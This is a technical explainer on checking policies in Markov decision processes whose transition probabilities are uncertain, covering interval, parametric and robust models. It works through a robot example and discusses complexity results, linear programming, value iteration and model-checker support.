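# Verifying policies when transition probabilities are uncertain: interval, parametric and robust Markov decision processes

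## What does it mean to verify a policy when the probabilities are uncertain?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions, where each action determines the probabilities of what happens next. Operations researchers have used MDPs to manage inventories since the 1950s, and much of robot planning, reliability analysis and reinforcement learning now relies on them. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Verifying a policy means checking that it meets a numerical requirement, for instance that the probability of a robot falling down the stairs is at most 0.25.

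Checking that a policy meets its guarantee is routine when the transition probabilities are known exactly. But they usually come from limited data or someone's estimate, and then the guarantee must hold for a whole set of models. This raises several different questions, some of which are as hard as solving arbitrary systems of polynomial inequalities.

### A robot on a wet floor

A robot moves along a walkway of three cells in a row: start, middle and dock. An open stairwell lies beyond the dock. A forward move normally carries the robot one cell, but the floor is wet, and with probability 0.2 the robot slides two cells. So from the start it reaches the middle with probability 0.8 and the dock with probability 0.2. From the middle it docks with probability 0.8 and falls into the stairwell with probability 0.2. In the middle it can also choose to back up to the start, where it has another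 chance to slide directly into the dock. It reverses slowly and does not slip, but it has no rear camera, and with probability 0.05 it falls off the side of the walkway. The run ends when the robot docks or falls.

This is an MDP with four states: start, middle, dock and fallen. A Markov chain has no choices, only a finite set of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. Fixing a policy, which some authors call a "strategy", "scheduler" or "adversary", removes the choice from an MDP. In general, a policy can depend on the whole history and can be randomized, but a memoryless policy depends only on the current state and turns the MDP into a Markov chain on the same states. If the robot always does the same thing in the same cell, it has two policies, "drive on" and "back up".

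The reachability probability of a set of target states is the probability of ever entering it. Here the target is the state "fallen", and a low number is good. Under "drive on" only one path leads there, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Under "back up" there are infinitely many, since the robot can go round the loop any number of times before it falls. Linear equations do the infinite sum in one step. Let x be the probability of ever falling from the start and y the same from the middle:

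x = 0.8y  
y = 0.05 + 0.95x

The solution is x = 1/6, about 0.167. Both policies meet a limit of 0.25. A model with a million states gives up to a million equations of the same kind, one for each state.

Finding the best policy looks harder, because two actions in each of n states make 2ⁿ memoryless policies even without coin flips. Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear inequalities, avoids the enumeration. It needs one inequality for each action in each state:

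maximise x + y subject to  
x ≤ 0.8y  
y ≤ 0.2 (drive on)  
y ≤ 0.05 + 0.95x (back up)

Each inequality caps a state's failure probability at what one action would give. The largest values that satisfy all the inequalities are the smallest failure probabilities any policy can achieve, here x = 0.16 and y = 0.2. The binding inequality for the middle cell is the one for "drive on". In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) recall the classical results that a policy needs neither memory nor randomness to reach the optimum, and that the linear program finds the optimal probability in polynomial time.

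Much of the literature uses discounted reward instead. The reward at step t has weight γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1, and the value of a policy is the expected total. Suppose the robot earns 1 when it docks and γ = 0.9. Then "drive on" has value 0.776 and "back up" only about 0.520. The robot falls almost equally often under both policies, but backing up takes longer. For a fixed memoryless policy with transition matrix P and reward vector r, the values again solve a linear system, v = r + γPv, so v = (I − γP)⁻¹r. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the run stops at each step with nothing more to earn. On that reading, 0.776 is a reachability probability, the chance that the robot docks before a random interruption that has probability 0.1 after each move.

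### Three ways to be unsure

Now suppose that tests on many wet floors show only that the robot slips between 10% and 30% of the time.

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. It represents every MDP with the same states and actions whose probabilities lie within the bounds and add up to one. The slip probabilities in the start and middle cells can each be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. If the robot drives on, it falls when it grips in the first cell and slips in the second, so its worst-case probability of falling is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is over the limit of 0.25. The idea goes back to *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991), which labels transitions with sets of allowed probabilities. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) added actions, and the journal version, *Bounded-parameter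 Markov decision processes* (2000), presents the model as an efficiently solvable special case of MDPs with imprecise parameters.

A failure probability of 0.27 is possible only if the floor is nearly dry in one cell and soaked in the next. If the real unknown is the grip of the tyres, that combination cannot occur. Junges and colleagues similarly call it unrealistic that, in an interval model, a coin's chance of heads may vary with the memory state of the agent who flips it. A parametric Markov chain or MDP removes the problem by writing the probabilities as polynomials in named parameters. Here the slip probability is p in both cells and the grip probability is 1 − p. A valuation assigns a number to each parameter, and a region is a set of valuations, in this case 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.3. "Drive on" now fails with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.21 in that region. *Symbolic and Parametric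 Model Checking of Discrete-Time Markov Chains* (Daws, 2005), a paper from a 2004 conference, is an early treatment of parametric Markov chains.

The most general form is the robust MDP, which allows any set of transition probabilities as its uncertainty set and evaluates a policy by the worst member. For example, the two slip probabilities might lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and differ by at most 0.05. The worst case for "drive on" is then 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. Robust MDPs became an active field around 2005. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warned that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities and gave an algorithm for the worst case. Grand-Clément traces the idea back to 1973.

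| Allowed slip probabilities | Form | Worst failure probability of "drive on" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in both cells | Exact MDP | 0.16 |
| One unknown p from 0.1 to 0.3, the same in both cells | Parametric MDP | 0.21 |
| Each from 0.1 to 0.3, at most 0.05 apart | Robust MDP | 0.225 |
| Each from 0.1 to 0.3, independently | Interval MDP | 0.27 |

Each set in this table contains the one above it, but the families of models nest in a different order. Every interval MDP is also a parametric MDP, because the modeller can give each uncertain transition its own parameter and use the interval bounds to define the region. Every parametric MDP with a region is also a robust MDP, whose uncertainty set contains the transition probabilities that the valuations in the region produce. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) remark in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the parametric and robust definitions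 closely resemble each other. The two research communities differ more in the questions they ask and the shapes of set for which they have fast algorithms than in their definitions.

### Nature, and how freely it may choose

Researchers describe the worst case as an imaginary opponent called nature, which sees the policy and then picks the transition probabilities in the uncertainty set that are worst for the policy. The policy's robust value is its value under those probabilities. A bound that holds under nature's choice also holds under the true probabilities, provided that they lie in the set.

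How much harm nature can do depends on whether its choice of probabilities for one state and action limits its choices for others. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state s and action a, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Nature can then choose the probabilities for "drive on" in the middle cell independently of its choices elsewhere. The uncertainty set of an interval MDP is always (s,a)-rectangular.

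An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, so actions in the same state may share an unknown. Suppose that water also makes reversing dangerous, and that in the middle cell the risk of going over the side when reversing is a quarter of the slip probability. Both actions in the middle cell then depend on one number, while the start cell has its own. The order of moves now matters, because if nature sees the robot's action first, it can choose the shared number that is worst for that action. Suilen and colleagues explain that the usual convention is that nature cannot see the action.

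If one unknown affects transitions in several states, the set of allowed models is non-rectangular. The parametric robot, with its single p, is the simplest case. Grand-Clément describes a test that combines two allowed models into a third, using the first model's transitions in some states and the second's in the others. In an s-rectangular set, the third model is always allowed. The parametric robot fails this test because the third model could have p = 0.1 in the start cell and p = 0.3 in the middle, whereas p must have the same value in both.

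Much of the theory depends on this definition. Grand-Clément observes that the value of a policy depends on the policy and on the transition probabilities in much the same algebraic way. Yet optimising over policies is easy, while optimising over transition probabilities in general is not. The set of policies is a product, since the choice of action in one state does not restrict the choice in another. A rectangular uncertainty set likewise lets nature choose the transition probabilities in each state independently, so the same step-by-step methods work. This freedom also makes the result pessimistic, as in the 0.27 above.

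### Which question is being asked?

Write f(π, P) for the failure probability of policy π under transition probabilities P, U for the uncertainty set and λ for the limit. The first question is the one in this report's title, whether a given policy meets the limit for every allowed model:

∀P ∈ U: f(π, P) ≤ λ

For a parametric model, this is called region verification, and the property must hold for every valuation in the region rather than for every P in U. With λ = 0.25, "drive on" passes in the parametric model but fails in the interval model.

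A designer who does not yet have a policy asks whether one exists that meets the limit for every allowed model:

∃π ∀P ∈ U: f(π, P) ≤ λ

Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies this threshold problem for discounted reward, where the value must reach at least a given number. The order of the quantifiers matters because ∀P ∃π does not by itself provide a policy that can be deployed without knowing P. If the robot's limit is tightened to 0.2 in the parametric model, "drive on" meets it when p is at most about 0.276, and "back up" meets it when p is at least 1/6. At least one of the two policies therefore works for every p in the region, but neither works for all of them: "drive on" fails with probability 0.21 at p = 0.3, and "back up" with probability about 0.31 at p = 0.1. An engineer who can measure the floor first can choose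 between them. One who must commit beforehand can use a randomized policy: a robot that drives on from the middle with probability 0.3 and otherwise backs up keeps its failure probability below 0.17 throughout the region.

The parametric literature often asks a third question, the feasibility problem. For a Markov chain, where no choice of action remains, it asks whether some valuation v in the region R meets the limit:

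∃v ∈ R: f(v) ≤ λ

For an MDP, one must also specify whether the limit should hold for some policy or for all policies. Feasibility is a sensible question when the parameters are design choices. Junges and colleagues use the example of a program that simulates a six-sided die by flipping two coins. With fair coins, the outcome "two" has probability 1/6. If one coin lands heads with probability 2/5 and the other with probability 7/10, the probability of "two" drops to 1/10. One can then ask how biased the coins may be if "two" must have a probability of at least 3/20. Someone buying the coins wants a feasible valuation, which is a pair of biases that meets this requirement.

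When the environment is unknown, a positive answer to the same feasibility question is nearly worthless as a safety claim. Some floor in the region lets the robot drive on with a failure probability of only 0.09, but the actual floor may be different. Feasibility is still useful for finding counterexamples. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, note that a specification is feasible in a region exactly when its negation does not hold throughout the region. A verifier can therefore search for a valuation that breaks the limit, and region verification succeeds when none exists.

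### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory classifies such questions by how the computation needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. Here, that size depends on the number of states, actions and parameters, and on the number of digits needed to write down the probabilities.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a polynomial in that size. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be reduced to it by a translation that takes very little computation. P-complete problems are probably hard to split across many processors. Comparing the optimal value of an exact MDP with a threshold is P-complete.

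NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer. coNP is the class for which every "no" answer has such a proof, for example a counterexample to a "for all" claim. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem on all inputs.

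The existential theory of the reals (ETR) is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The name also refers to the class of all problems that reduce to it in polynomial time. A solution cannot always serve as a short proof of a "yes" answer, because it may be irrational, like √2, and its digits cannot be written out in full. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer and Cardinal, 2024) collects problems from geometry, graph drawing and game theory for which this class, not NP, is the right measure of difficulty. Feasibility for parametric Markov chains with arbitrarily many parameters is another such problem.

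PSPACE, which contains all the classes above, allows any amount of time as long as the memory stays polynomial. ETR lies between NP and PSPACE, but its exact position was still unknown in early 2025, according to *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025).

A worst-case result describes the hardest inputs of each size, so it often predicts practical performance poorly. Linear programming solves MDPs with exact probabilities in polynomial time, yet *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) reports that value iteration performs much better for reachability in the well-known tools. Value iteration repeatedly recomputes each state's value from its successors' values until they settle. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes it as the default in PRISM and Storm, two programs that check probabilistic models automatically. Parameter synthesis is hard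 in the worst case, and Jansen and colleagues recall a referee who called it "unlikely to ever result in practical advancements", but their survey describes tools that handle parametric models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

A hardness result gives practitioners reason not to expect a method that is exact and fast on every input, and it can show which restriction would help. For instance, feasibility for parametric Markov chains becomes solvable in polynomial time once the number of parameters is fixed, however many states the chain has.

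## How is a fixed policy checked when each probability lies in an interval?

Fixing a memoryless policy in an interval MDP leaves an interval Markov chain, in which each state has one uncertain distribution over its successors and only nature makes choices. The worst case of 0.27 for the robot that drives on was easy to find by hand, but this is rarely true in a larger model. The successor nature should favour in one state depends on how bad each successor is, which in turn depends on nature's choices from that successor onward.

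Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013) proved in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains* that a polynomial-time algorithm finds the worst case, even though nature also seems to have exponentially many options in each state. Their proof is easiest to follow for a success probability, so let the value of a state be the probability that the robot docks from there, which nature tries to keep low. "Drive on" then has a robust value of 0.73, just short of the 0.75 it needs. For a failure probability, one swaps minimum and maximum throughout.

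### The corners of an interval set

Take a state with three successors whose values are 1, 0.6 and 0. Their probabilities lie in [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.05, 0.2] and must add up to one. The allowed distributions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, which in this case is a hexagon. The expected value of the next state is a linear function of the probabilities, so it reaches its minimum at a corner, and nature needs to compare only six distributions:

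| Probabilities of the successors with values 1, 0.6 and 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.55, 0.4, 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.89 |

With more successors, there are quickly too many corners to compare. In *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, Haddad and Monmege (2016) observe that at most one probability at a corner lies strictly between its bounds, and that the number of corners can grow like n·2ⁿ⁻¹ in a model with n states. An action with 20 successors, each with the interval [0, 0.1], has 184,756 corners, one for each choice of the ten successors that get 0.1. With 40 successors and the interval [0, 0.05], there are about 138 billion.

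A greedy procedure finds nature's corner without listing the others. It first gives every successor its lower bound. In the example, these add up to 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to distribute. The worst successor, with value 0, gets another 0.15, which brings it to its upper bound. The next worst, with value 0.6, could take another 0.3 but gets the remaining 0.2. The best successor, with value 1, stays at its lower bound. The result is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with value 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68. Distributing the 0.35 to the best successor first gives the best case, (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), with value 0.89.

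The greedy answer is optimal because any other allowed distribution gives some successor more than its lower bound while a worse successor is still below its upper bound. Moving a little probability from the better successor to the worse one never raises the expected value. Suilen and colleagues give the procedure as twelve lines of pseudocode. The slowest step is sorting the n successors, which takes time proportional to n log n. The values affect the chosen probabilities only through their ranking, so values of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 would have led to the same probabilities.

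### A linear program that nobody writes out

The greedy procedure needs to know the successors' values, and these are what the verifier is trying to compute. The linear program for exact MDPs avoids this circle by computing all the values at once. It carries over, because an interval Markov chain is like an MDP in which nature is the agent and the corners are its actions. Chen and colleagues therefore write:

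maximise the sum of all xₛ subject to  
xₛ ≤ Σ μ(s′) xₛ′ for every state s and every corner μ of its polytope  
xₛ = 1 if s is a target state

For the robot that drives on, x stands for the start cell and y for the middle cell. In each cell, nature has two corners, which are slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. These give the inequalities x ≤ 0.1 + 0.9y, x ≤ 0.3 + 0.7y, y ≤ 0.9 and y ≤ 0.7. The largest solution is y = 0.7 and x = 0.73.

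The standard treatment of such programs adds the constraint xₛ = 0 for every state s from which nature can avoid the target altogether, which the paper leaves out. Without it, the state of a fallen robot that stays where it is contributes only the inequality x ≤ x, and the maximum is infinite. A graph search finds these states before the program is solved. Nature can stay inside a set of states forever if, from each state in the set, the lower bounds on the probabilities of leaving the set are all zero and the upper bounds on the probabilities of staying in it add up to at least one.

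The program has few variables but may have exponentially many inequalities, which the ellipsoid method can handle. The method keeps an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval, that is certain to contain the solution, and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, the method makes a flat cut through the centre and discards the half that cannot contain the solution. If the centre violates no inequality, the method discards the half where the objective is lower. It then encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid and repeats. Around 1980, three groups of researchers independently noticed that the method can use a separation oracle instead of a list of the inequalities. A separation oracle is a procedure that takes a candidate point and either confirms that it satisfies every inequality or returns one that it violates.

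The oracle solves nature's local problem in every state, using the candidate y for the successors' values. The minimum for state s, written zₛ, is the smallest right-hand side among all the inequalities for that state, so the candidate satisfies all of them exactly when yₛ ≤ zₛ. If yₛ is larger, the corner where nature attains the minimum gives a violated inequality. Suppose the candidate values for the robot are 0.8 in the start cell and 0.7 in the middle cell. The middle value satisfies its inequalities. In the start cell, nature can force the value down to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, which is below 0.8, so the oracle returns x ≤ 0.1 + 0.9y, where x and y here are the values of the start and middle cells.

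Chen and colleagues solve the local problem as a small linear program, though the greedy procedure would also work. The number of rounds depends on the number of states and the number of digits in the coefficients. Chen and colleagues check that no corner needs more than polynomially many digits, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time. Earlier papers had shown only that model checking for a temporal logic that includes reachability is P-hard and in coNP when nature may choose the probabilities again at every visit to a state.

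### Why the problem is no easier than solving an MDP

Reachability in interval Markov chains is also P-hard, so it is P-complete. The proof turns any exact MDP into an interval Markov chain. For the original robot, with slip probability 0.2 everywhere and a free choice in the middle cell, the construction adds two states, "about to drive on" and "about to back up". From the middle, the robot moves to each of them with a probability in [0, 1], then continues with the exact probabilities of that action. Nature now makes the robot's decision, and the lowest failure probability it can achieve is 0.16, the optimum of the MDP. Nature may also split the probability between the two new states, but that corresponds to a randomised policy and does not lower the failure probability further.

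An algorithm for interval chains therefore also solves MDPs with exact probabilities. When probabilities are exact, checking a fixed policy only requires solving a system of linear equations, which parallel algorithms can do very fast in theory. With intervals, checking a fixed policy is as hard to parallelize as finding the best policy in an MDP with exact probabilities.

### A second proof, by duality

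In their 2026 paper on the complexity of robust MDPs, Suilen and Pérez prove a related result without using the ellipsoid method's cuts. They show that evaluating a fixed deterministic memoryless policy for discounted reward is in P when the uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular and linear inequalities describe the allowed distributions for each state and action. Such sets include intervals and sets that limit the total deviation from an estimated distribution.

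They start from a linear program with infinitely many constraints. The value v(s) of each state must satisfy

v(s) ≤ R(s) + γ Σ u(s′) v(s′) for every allowed distribution u,

where R(s) is the reward for the policy's action in s. The words "for every" are the obstacle. Linear-programming duality gets rid of them: the minimum of one linear program equals the maximum of another, called its dual. To show that a minimum is at least some number, it is then enough to exhibit one point of the dual.

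With intervals, one can see what such a point looks like. Pick any number λ. The probabilities μᵢ add up to one, so the expected value of the successors is λ + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ − λ). A successor whose value is above λ adds at least its lower bound times vᵢ − λ. A successor whose value is below λ subtracts at most its upper bound times λ − vᵢ. For the three successors above, λ = 0.5 gives

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

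So no allowed distribution has an expected value below 0.66. A single λ is enough to prove such a bound, without checking any corners. Choosing λ = 0.6 gives a better bound of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68, which is exactly the worst case. The best λ is the value of the successor at which the greedy procedure ran out of probability.

Suilen and Pérez add the dual variables to the program and let the solver choose them along with the values. If the allowed distributions in state s are those with Du ≤ b, for a matrix D and a vector b that may differ from state to state, the constraints for s become

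v(s) + bᵀw ≤ R(s)  
−Dᵀw = γv  
w ≥ 0

with a separate vector w for each state. If no state needs more than m inequalities, the program has at most (m + 1)|S| variables and (2m + 1)|S| constraints, where |S| is the number of states. For 20 successors with intervals, m is 42: two bounds for each successor and two inequalities to make the probabilities add up to one. The same set had 184,756 corners.

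An ordinary solver can handle this program unchanged. According to the paper, a separation oracle would also have proved its result, but the dual version has the practical advantage that one can write it out in full. The dual also works for reachability in interval chains, once the graph search has determined which values are zero.

### Robust value iteration

Model checkers mostly avoid both linear programs. Haddad and Monmege say that exact methods of this kind seem unable to scale to large systems, and the usual choice is value iteration. For a fixed policy π, the robust value satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, which relates each state's value to those of its successors:

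V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ min Σ μ(s′) V(s′)

The minimum is over all distributions μ that the model allows for state s and action π(s). If the policy is randomised, one computes the right-hand side separately for each action and averages the results, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For reachability, there is no reward or discount, and the target states have value 1.

Robust value iteration starts with V = 0 outside the target and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, running the greedy procedure once per state in each sweep. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* described such an algorithm, interval policy evaluation, in 2000. The algorithm computes a worst-case and a best-case value for each state, which bound the tightest interval containing that state's value in every exact MDP within the bounds.

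With discounting, a program can stop when a sweep hardly changes the values and still bound the remaining error. Each sweep multiplies the largest difference between any two value functions by at most γ. If a further sweep would change no value by more than δ, the distance e between the current values and the true robust value satisfies e ≤ δ + γe, so e is at most δ/(1 − γ). *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses this test, stopping when the last change is at most (1 − γ)ε for an accuracy of ε. With γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.001 requires a last change of at most 0.0001.

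Reachability has γ = 1, so the bound no longer applies. Suppose the robot backs up from the middle cell, and let V now be the probability of falling, so that nature maximises. The worst slip probability in the start cell is 0.1, because a slip there takes the robot straight to the dock. The true failure probability from the start is 0.045/0.145, about 0.3103. If each sweep updates the middle cell and then the start, it replaces the estimate x for the start by 0.045 + 0.855x. After 26 sweeps neither value changes by more than 0.001, and a program that stops there returns 0.3051. If the limit were 0.308, the program would accept a policy that exceeds it. Stopping early always underestimates a failure probability, because the iteration increases from zero and never exceeds the true value.

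Much larger errors are possible. Haddad and Monmege ran PRISM on an exact Markov chain whose starting state lies midway between the target and a dead end, ten steps from each, so the true probability of reaching the target is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001 on the absolute change, PRISM stopped after ten sweeps and returned 0.000977. With the same threshold on the relative change, it took 780 sweeps and returned 0.198. In both cases it reported convergence and gave no warning. The same errors can occur with interval chains, since an exact chain is an interval chain whose intervals have width zero.

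### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs a second sequence that starts from 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two sequences, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. "Interval" here means the gap between two estimates of one number, and the method also works when the transition probabilities are known exactly. On the chain for which PRISM gave a wrong answer, it needed 10,548 sweeps and returned the range from 0.4995 to 0.5005. For the robot that backs up, the gap falls below 0.001 after 45 sweeps, with bounds of about 0.3101 and 0.3109. A limit of 0.308 is clearly violated, because the lower bound is above it.

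However, the upper sequence can get stuck. Suppose nature can keep the robot circling between two cells forever. If both cells have the upper value 1, each update gives both cells the value 1 again, although a robot that circles forever never falls. Haddad and Monmege therefore first find all such traps. When nature minimises, they merge the traps outside the target into a single state with value 0. When nature maximises, they shrink each trap to one state and keep only the transitions that leave it. The two sequences then converge to the same number.

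Intervals complicate this step, because nature may give an exit probability zero when its lower bound is zero, even if its upper bound is positive. Haddad and Monmege find the traps in polynomial time without listing corners. When nature maximises and could close every exit of a trap, they force a small positive probability of leaving. They use one over the common denominator of the interval bounds, since the smallest positive probability of leaving at any corner is hard to compute. Suilen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining interval MDPs so that every transition that exists has a lower bound above zero. Under a fixed policy, all the allowed Markov chains then have the same graph, and the only traps are sets of states that no transition leaves.

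*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a different method. Its algorithm fixes the values of states that surely win or lose, computes nature's local response separately for the lower and upper values, and multiplies the upper values by a factor α < 1 in each round. The factor keeps the upper values from stalling, but it acts as a discount, so they can converge to a number below the true probability, by an amount that depends on α.

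None of these iterations runs in polynomial time in the sense of the theorem. Haddad and Monmege's bound for exact models is I⌈log ε / log(1 − ηᴵ)⌉ sweeps, where η is the smallest positive transition probability and I is the number of steps within which every state has some path to an end state. On their ten-step chain the bound is about 70,000 sweeps, nearly seven times what the run needed, and it roughly doubles with each extra step. Value iteration works well in practice because few models require the process to succeed many times in a row to reach an end state.

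Rounding also causes errors, because computers do not store most decimal fractions exactly. For ordinary MDPs, *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) presents an implementation in standard computer arithmetic, with correctness proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

### What the model checkers support

PRISM has handled interval Markov chains and interval MDPs since July 2023, when Parker (2023), in *PRISM 4.8*, announced the feature. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, describe the input format, in which a modeller simply writes an interval where a probability would stand. The robot that drives on takes two lines, with cells numbered from 0 for the start to 3 for fallen:

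```
[] cell=0 -> [0.7,0.9]:(cell'=1) + [0.1,0.3]:(cell'=2);
[] cell=1 -> [0.7,0.9]:(cell'=2) + [0.1,0.3]:(cell'=3);
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F cell=3 ]` returns the highest probability of reaching cell 3, which is the 0.27 found by hand. According to PRISM's manual page *Uncertain Models*, `Pmin` gives the lowest. If the policy is not fixed, the query must specify `min` or `max` twice, once for the policy and once for nature. PRISM uses robust value iteration and also supports expected rewards and some temporal-logic properties.

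The stopping rule remains a weak point. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) reported that PRISM used an unsound criterion for interval models and offered no guarantee on the result. They said the same of *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a Julia package focused on parallel value iteration, which was faster and used less memory than existing tools in its developers' tests. Their own prototype gives upper and lower bounds for a wide range of uncertainty sets, provided that the possible successors of each action are known and only their probabilities are uncertain. It solved models with a million states in under a minute. PRISM 4.11 has since been released, on 9 October 2026, and its main listed changes include discounted rewards and solution by linear programming for exact MDPs.

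Some of Storm's support is more recent. Version 1.11.0 improved the handling of interval models (Storm, 2025). Version 1.12.0 added verification of interval Markov chains in March (Storm, 2026), and version 1.13.0 added properties that limit the number of steps in May, for both interval Markov chains and interval MDPs. The Python interface released with version 1.13.0 also supports exact intervals.

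When a tool gives no guarantee and its result is close to the limit, the user can still check it. The distributions nature chose in the last sweep, one for each state, define a Markov chain with exact probabilities, and solving its linear equations gives a candidate for the robust value. The user then runs the greedy procedure once more in every state with the new values. If it cannot make any value worse, and every transition has a lower bound above zero, the candidate is exact. If it can, the user switches to the distributions that make those values worse and solves the equations again.

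## Does it matter whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed?

The robot that backs up from the middle cell can cross the start cell many times in one run. Its chance of slipping there lies between 0.1 and 0.3, but the interval alone doesn't determine whether that probability is the same at every crossing. The floor may have a single slip probability that nobody has measured exactly, or somebody may be mopping, so that the probability is different each time.

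*Model-Checking Markov Chains in the presence of Uncertainties* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2006) names these two readings of an interval chain. In an "uncertain Markov chain", nature picks one of the allowed chains at the start and keeps it. In an "interval Markov decision process", nature picks a new distribution at every visit to a state and may base its choice on the whole history. The second name can mislead because only nature makes choices in the model. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) calls the readings "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step". The two papers disagree about which one Jonsson and Larsen intended in 1991. Below, nature is "fixed" under the first reading and "changing" under the second.

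Even when the unknown probabilities are fixed, the slip probabilities may differ between the start and middle cells. Fixed means only that each state's distribution stays the same over time.

### Why reachability comes out the same

The two readings agree on the probability of reaching a target, and Chen and colleagues give a short proof. A changing nature can copy any fixed one by choosing the same distribution at every visit to a state, so its worst case is at least as bad. Conversely, nature again acts like the agent in an MDP whose actions are the corners, since every other allowed distribution is a random mixture of them. Such an agent needs neither memory nor randomization, so nature has a best policy that selects one corner per state. This policy produces one of the allowed chains, which a fixed nature could also have picked.

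Each time the robot returns to the start, it faces the same future. The slip probability that is worst on the first crossing is therefore worst on every later one, and the failure probability is at most about 0.3103 whether the slip probability stays fixed or varies. The same argument applies to discounted reward, where nature again has a memoryless best reply. Bart and colleagues proved that fixed and varying probabilities give equivalent results for reachability even when the interval endpoints contain parameters.

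Someone who needs only a reachability probability can thus run the polynomial algorithm without finding out how the floor behaves.

### Where two requirements drive them apart

Many specifications combine several probabilities, and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a common language for writing them. A basic PCTL requirement is P≤0.25[F fallen], which holds in a state if the probability of ever falling from there is at most 0.25. The letter F stands for "eventually", X for "in the next step" and U for "until". One can join requirements with "and", "or" and "not", or nest them. For example, P≥0.9[F P≤0.1[X fallen]] requires a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching a state from which the probability of falling in the next step is at most 0.1. Logicians call PCTL a branching-time logic because it evaluates each requirement in a state, over all the runs that branch off from there.

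Sen and colleagues observed that the readings can give different answers once a formula contains two probability requirements, nested or not. Take the robot that drives on, with slip probability p in the start cell and q in the middle, each between 0.1 and 0.3, and the formula

P≤0.2[X dock] or P≤0.24[F fallen].

Every allowed chain satisfies it. If p is at most 0.2, the first requirement holds. If p is larger, the robot grips in the start cell with probability below 0.8, so it falls with probability below 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the second requirement holds.

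Under the reading in which the probabilities can change, a requirement holds only if it holds against every possible nature, and the definition applies this test to each requirement separately. The first requirement fails when p = 0.3. The second fails when p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, which give a failure probability of 0.27. Neither requirement holds, so the formula is false.

No actual mopping could make both requirements fail, because the robot that drives on crosses the start cell only once, and whatever p is on that crossing, one of the two holds. The formula still fails because nature may choose a different p for each requirement. A stricter definition would make nature commit to one strategy for the whole formula, but Chen and colleagues point out that the problem would then be undecidable, meaning no algorithm could solve it on all inputs.

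Negation needs care for the same reason. In an exact chain, "at most 0.2" and "not more than 0.2" are the same condition. Against a changing nature, P≤0.2[X dock] holds only if every choice keeps the probability at or below 0.2, whereas "not P>0.2[X dock]" holds if at least one choice does. For the robot, the first formula is false and the second is true, even though the allowed fixed chain with p = 0.3 violates the second. A pass against a changing nature guarantees a pass for every fixed chain if the formula joins unnested requirements using only "and" and "or".

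### What it costs to keep the probabilities fixed

If the unknown probabilities can change during a run, a model checker can work through a PCTL formula from the inside out. It marks the states where an inner requirement holds, then treats the marks as ordinary labels when it evaluates the next requirement. Chen and colleagues showed that the whole task is P-complete, because its hardest step is a reachability problem. Sen and colleagues had earlier placed the task in PSPACE, and *Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains* (Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger, 2008) lowered that bound to coNP.

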